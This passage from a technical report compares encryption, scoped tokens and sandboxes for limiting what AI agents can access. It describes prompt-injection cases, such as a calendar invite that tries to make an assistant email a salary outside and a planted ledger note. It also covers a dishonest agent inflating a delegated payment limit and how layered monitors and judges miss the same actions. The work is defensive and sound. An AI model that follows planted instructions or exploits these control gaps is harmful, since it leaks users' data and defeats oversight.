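| Objects | Any file with its own key | Any file the service's scopes can name | Any file or folder on the machine |
| Operations | Reading, but not writing alone | Each operation the service distinguishes | Reading, writing and running programs |
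| Duration | No expiry | Until a set time | Until someone deletes the sandbox |
| Recipient | Who can decrypt a file | Only where the service does the sending | Which sites, but not which people |
| Use | No | No | No |
| Whom the user must trust | The key issuer and every program that holds a key | The authorization server and the service that checks the token | The kernel or hypervisor, and whoever fills the sandbox |
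| Smallest unit | A file, or even a database cell | Often a whole account | A file |
| Effect of revocation | Protects later versions, after a change of keys | Stops new requests, at once or when the token expires | Stops the agent and deletes its copies |
| Cost in useful work | Search and similar features stop working | Requests for more access interrupt the task | Files and tools may be missing |

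None of the mechanisms fully controls who receives the data. If Maya's software encrypts the finished summary for her, anyone else who obtains the file has only ciphertext, but she can still forward the readable text. A sandbox can block every site except the mail service, but messages to Maya and to a supplier both go through that service.

Some office software comes close to controlling how data is used. Microsoft's guidance on Copilot, its office assistant, describes a usage right called EXTRACT, which permits copying text out of an encrypted file. If a user may view a file but lacks this right, Copilot gives them a link to the file but doesn't summarise it. Microsoft's software has to enforce this distinction, not the encryption, because the user's program decrypts the file with or without EXTRACT.

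The revocation row applies when the agent's program can keep a key. Google's *Client-side encryption FAQ* describes a different arrangement, in which the customer controls the service that stores the keys. An administrator can then revoke a user's access to the keys, including keys the user generated. This is much less work than re-encrypting files, but it stops only programs that have to fetch the key again.

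Encryption prevents more useful work than the other two mechanisms because the service can't process data it can't read. According to AODocs, which makes document management software for Google Drive, search and text extraction don't work on files encrypted this way. Microsoft offers Double Key Encryption for a company's most sensitive files, and Copilot can't use those files even when the user has them open.

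The table also leaves out limits on what an agent can learn by combining many permitted reads, which none of the mechanisms provides. For example, an agent allowed to read each of a supplier's invoices could work out the supplier's total sales to the company, even if nobody meant to reveal that figure. Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements for authorizing agents. They gave sandboxing the top rating for enforcing limits on a machine, and capabilities the top rating for ensuring that permissions only narrow, but they found that none of the ten families more than partially limited what an agent could learn from combined reads.

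### An office assistant on a shared drive

Suppose Maya uses an assistant all day to find, compare and summarise files on the drive. Scoped credentials should be the main control here, because the drive already checks every request and can refuse one file while returning another. Encrypting all 4,000 files would break the search that the assistant depends on. A sandbox around the assistant couldn't tell a request for a contract from one for payroll. If the drive can't limit a credential to selected files, a credential broker can check the file number in each request.

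Encryption suits the few files that no assistant should ever read. If the company protects payroll with Double Key Encryption, Copilot can't summarise it, but the company loses little because nobody needs that summary.

An assistant that serves several people is harder to limit. Microsoft's Channel Agent answers questions in a Teams channel, where everyone can read the answer. It checks whether the person asking is allowed to extract text from the source but doesn't check the other members, so the answer could show them information they aren't allowed to see. Microsoft warns the person asking of this risk and lets administrators turn the agent off.

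In *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock describes the same problem with two users, Alice and Bob. An agent that uses everything Alice may read can leak her data to Bob, but limiting it to what both may read makes it less useful to Alice. Reusing an answer saved from Alice's request for Bob also leaks data, even if her request was permitted. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that solves the whole problem.

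### A coding agent on a laptop

A coding agent runs compilers, tests and scripts that open files directly on the disk. No service checks a token for this access, and the programs need the files unencrypted. Only the operating system handles all of these file requests, so the sandbox should be the main mechanism. But *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that a sandbox is effective only if it mediates all the relevant effects, so it must also cover the agent's built-in file tools and MCP servers.

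Tokens still matter for services outside the laptop, such as the code repository. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes PORTICO, which issues a token for one subtask and revokes it when the subtask ends. An agent given permission to publish a package would lose it before moving on to another bug. The same review counted six papers on access control and only one on network egress. This imbalance is worrying because egress rules are often the last barrier after an agent has read a secret.

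### A chain of agents across several companies

Suppose Maya's agent asks a freight company's agent for shipping costs, and that agent consults a third agent at a customs broker. A sandbox can protect each company's machines, but Maya can't inspect or configure the other companies' sandboxes. Scoped credentials should therefore again be the main protection, provided every company can verify where the authority came from and that nobody has widened it.

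*AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, points out that with ordinary OAuth, each company needs its own authorization server and can't verify another company's tokens unless the two have arranged it beforehand. Macaroons don't solve this for companies that don't trust each other, because any company that can verify a macaroon can also forge one.

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) demonstrated this risk in a simulated medical claim. A patient's agent authorised a reimbursement, and a hospital's agent passed the claim to an insurer's agent. Each agent signed its requests with its own private key. A keyed hash protected the authorisation, and the agents that created or checked the hash shared its key.

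The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including impersonation, altered amounts and repeated requests. It accepted the other, in which the researchers expanded the hospital's scope to include approving reimbursements. The test covered only the delegation path check, which confirmed that the right agents appeared in the right order but didn't compare each scope with the previous one.

In a separate experiment, the hospital's agent was dishonest and held the shared key. It raised the authorised maximum from 120 to 9,000 euros, recomputed the hash and signed the new request with its own valid key. Every check passed, because a correct hash proves only that someone with the key produced it. Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the originator's signature on the authorisation throughout the chain. Biscuit, a token design similar to macaroons, uses public-key signatures, so a company can check a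 token without being able to forge one.

Encryption has a supporting role in such a chain. It can keep the freight company from reading a confidential price that passes through it to the customs broker, as with the credit score that passed through three agents.

### How a restriction gets lost between layers

A combined system can permit something nobody approved even when every component works correctly. In Zhou and Zhang's mail example, the policy correctly permitted sending one summary to Alice, but the resulting token granted general permission to send mail, so the mail service accepted a message to Bob. Checking the token's signature more carefully wouldn't have helped, because the token didn't include the limits on content and recipient.

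The full form of their condition is

α(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧.

It reads from the inside out:

- *P* is the approved policy: send *S* to Alice.
- *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and rules that implement the policy. Here it is a token for sending mail.
- *E*(*M*(*P*)) is everything those controls allow to happen. Here it is any message to anyone.
- α translates those effects into the policy's terms. A request containing Bob's address and an attachment number becomes "send *S* to Bob".
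- ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits. Here it contains only "send *S* to Alice".

The condition requires the policy to permit everything the controls allow. Here the controls allow "Send *S* to Bob" but the policy doesn't permit it, so the condition is false. The controls don't have to allow everything the policy permits. A mail service that refused every message would satisfy the condition, but the agent couldn't complete its task.

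Software can check the condition if the policy and the tool descriptions use a sufficiently simple logic, no route can bypass the controls, and α includes every effect that a request could have. If the agent writes to a mailing list, for example, α must include everyone who might be on the list.

Zhou and Zhang suggest writing an effect contract for each tool that lists what data it can access or send, who can receive that data and what changes the tool can make. A check that relies on the contract may block permitted work if the contract lists an effect the tool can't produce, or allow a violation if the contract omits a real effect.

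Microsoft's guidance gives several examples of restrictions that are set in one part of a system but not applied in another. Copilot in the Edge browser can use encrypted content from the active tab even if the user lacks the EXTRACT right, unless the company has set up data loss prevention in Edge. A "Confidential" label on a Teams team doesn't carry over to the messages in its channels, so a Copilot summary of those messages doesn't show the label.

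### Do the existing standards fit together?

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined whether existing standards could confine an agent whose model an attacker fully controls. They considered four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains permissions beyond its task, and a compromised sub-agent. From these they derived eight requirements, including permissions that can only narrow, tokens bound to their holder, quick revocation, and checks that run outside the model.

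One study first assessed the default settings of four widely used frameworks. It ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and reviewed MCP's authorization rules. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the requirements, so developers must add all the protection themselves. MCP fully met one requirement, short-lived tokens, and partly met five others.

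They then rated nine standards and credential designs, including OAuth, token exchange and macaroons, and found that none covered all eight requirements. Their ratings imply that even all nine combined would not fully meet the requirements, because no design received full marks for revocation or tamper-evident records. The ratings reflect their own reading of the specifications, and their two tables are inconsistent about how well MCP handles key rotation, revocation and audit.

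To show that the ideas can work together, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker in about 160 lines of Python. It checks every tool call, and at each handover it issues a short-lived token that grants less access than the last and works only for the receiving agent. The broker stopped all four threats and 11 attacks on its own design, and it rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with 8,100 when it received the parent's full token. The 8,100 is the size of the test environment, so the more useful finding is that the number of actions available to the sub-agent stayed in line with the size of its task.

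This is good evidence that the ideas are compatible, but weaker evidence that existing products are. The broker imitates the standards in its own code, so the tests didn't show whether separate implementations would interpret a scope the same way. One secret protects all its tokens, so companies in a chain would have to trust whoever ran the broker. The tests used no live model, the code is unreleased, and the paper comes from VotalAI, which sells a related product. The broker checks only the tool and the resource, so it couldn't have kept Birch's prices out of the email to Alder.

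### Where the check runs

Surapani and colleagues applied their seven requirements to three complete arrangements: MCP with OAuth inside one company, Amazon's Bedrock Agents, and a workflow between agents at different companies. They assessed the first two from published documentation. The third is an illustration, because they found no documented system of that kind.

MCP and Bedrock both substantially covered expiry and checks on each call. Bedrock was better at identifying which agent made a request and at keeping records, while MCP was better at specifying what someone had delegated. The cross-company workflow met none of the seven requirements. No arrangement ensured that permissions narrowed at each handover, because the components passed along a credential but no description of the task. In Bedrock, for example, an agent that helps another works under a role's permissions, which may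 be much broader than the user's request requires.

In one example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a forbidden request to email the user's salary to an outside address.

1. The system grants permission to read that week's calendar and nothing else.
2. The assistant reads the invitations, and the system labels their text as untrusted.
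3. The model tries to look up the salary. The check refuses, because the task doesn't cover the human resources system.
4. The model tries to send an email to the outside address. The check refuses again, because the user didn't grant permission to send anything and the request came from untrusted text.
5. The system records the decision and shows it to the user, who can confirm the refusal, allow the action once or permit a narrower version.

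Neither refusal depends on recognising the invitation as an attack. But the result at step 4 depends on where the check runs.

| Location of the check | What it can base a decision on | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The proposed tool and its arguments | Where the arguments came from, unless other software supplies this, and calls that a sub-agent makes directly |
| In the email tool's adapter | The recipient | Whether the user asked for the message |
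| At the mail service | The token and the recipient | The task, so it must refuse all outside mail or allow this message |
| In the program coordinating the agents, with a record of sources | The task and the text behind the request | Calls that bypass this program |

A company needs checks in both the coordinating program, which has the information to make the right decision, and the mail service, which can block requests that bypass that program. For Maya's summary, the coordinating program could confirm that she asked for it, and the mail service could refuse to send to anyone but her.

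### Do layers add up?

The usual argument for using several layers is that their probabilities of missing an attack multiply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that if layer *i* misses an attack with probability *m*<sub>*i*</sub> and the layers fail independently, the attack succeeds with probability *m*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>2</sub> × … × *m*<sub>*n*</sub>. Three layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand.

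The objection is that layers often enforce the same policy. Suppose the company's list of files for supplier tasks includes payroll by mistake. If software uses that list to wrap keys, issue tokens and fill the sandbox, all three mechanisms give the agent the payroll file, and each one works exactly as designed. If *q* is the probability of such a mistake, the probability of a leak is

*q* + (1 − *q*) *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>*m*<sub>3</sub>.

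With *q* = 5% and each *m* = 10%, this is about 5.1%. A fourth layer of the same quality would reduce it only to 5.01%, but halving *q* would reduce it to 2.6%.

In Hagverdiyev's experiment, limiting the token to the task already blocked every harmful request, so binding it to its sender or moving the decision to a separate policy engine couldn't improve the result. All three versions used the same correct list, and if that list had been wrong, all three would have allowed the same wrong requests. Sender-binding is still worthwhile against stolen tokens, which the comparison didn't involve.

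Layers can also share a faulty component. In January 2026, customers found that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, despite company policies to prevent it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that a code error let Copilot use labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. The policy relied on the labels, so they worked as a single control, which the error defeated. Encryption also added little at Vercel, where the attacker's internal access was enough to decrypt the ordinary variables.

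Silverlock's design tries to keep its layers separate. In one example, a finance agent collects a payment processor's report and compares it with the company's ledgers. The system removes the agent's ability to contact the processor before the report reaches the model. The agent then reads a planted note in a ledger with instructions to attach the account history to a support case at the processor. The check on tool calls blocks this, and a separate network check blocks any direct connection, so a bug in one check does not disable the other.

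But both checks use the same task policy, which Silverlock calls "a common dependency". Silverlock requires the system to fail closed, refusing requests when the policy is unavailable. This helps if the policy server crashes, but not if it supplies the wrong policy.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks on agents' actions fail together. The test used 560 actions that a system should block, a set of 174 fixed rules and four language models acting as judges. Yang converts the results into an effective number of layers,

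*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*,

where *P* is the share of actions that every layer missed and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. Two layers that fail independently give *n* = 2.

The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. Seven actions got past both, close to the 8 expected if their misses were independent, so *n* was about 2.1. With two judges that each missed 10.5%, about 6 actions should have got past both if their misses were independent, but 29 did, so *n* was only 1.3. Across all the pairs, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, and the rules plus a judge were equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1.

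Using different kinds of check therefore seems to help more than using several of the same kind, though each check must also be effective. On one set of 87 actions, mostly involving cloud systems and software infrastructure, the rules missed 46. Nobody adapted the actions to evade the checks, and Yang found no proof that the checks were fully independent. Yang also didn't test keys, tokens or sandboxes.

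Having different people or models write the same check isn't enough either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance. A later replication with 48 programs written by coding agents also found many shared failures.

The arithmetic works reasonably well for bugs in unrelated mechanisms, but poorly for mistakes in a policy the mechanisms share. Protecting against those mistakes requires a separate decision about each mechanism's limits. Maya could choose the three contracts that go into the sandbox, while the payroll department decides who gets the payroll key and an administrator excludes payroll from every agent's token. If Maya selects the payroll file by accident, the sandbox receives only ciphertext. The agent has no key to decrypt it, and its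 token doesn't allow it to fetch a readable copy.
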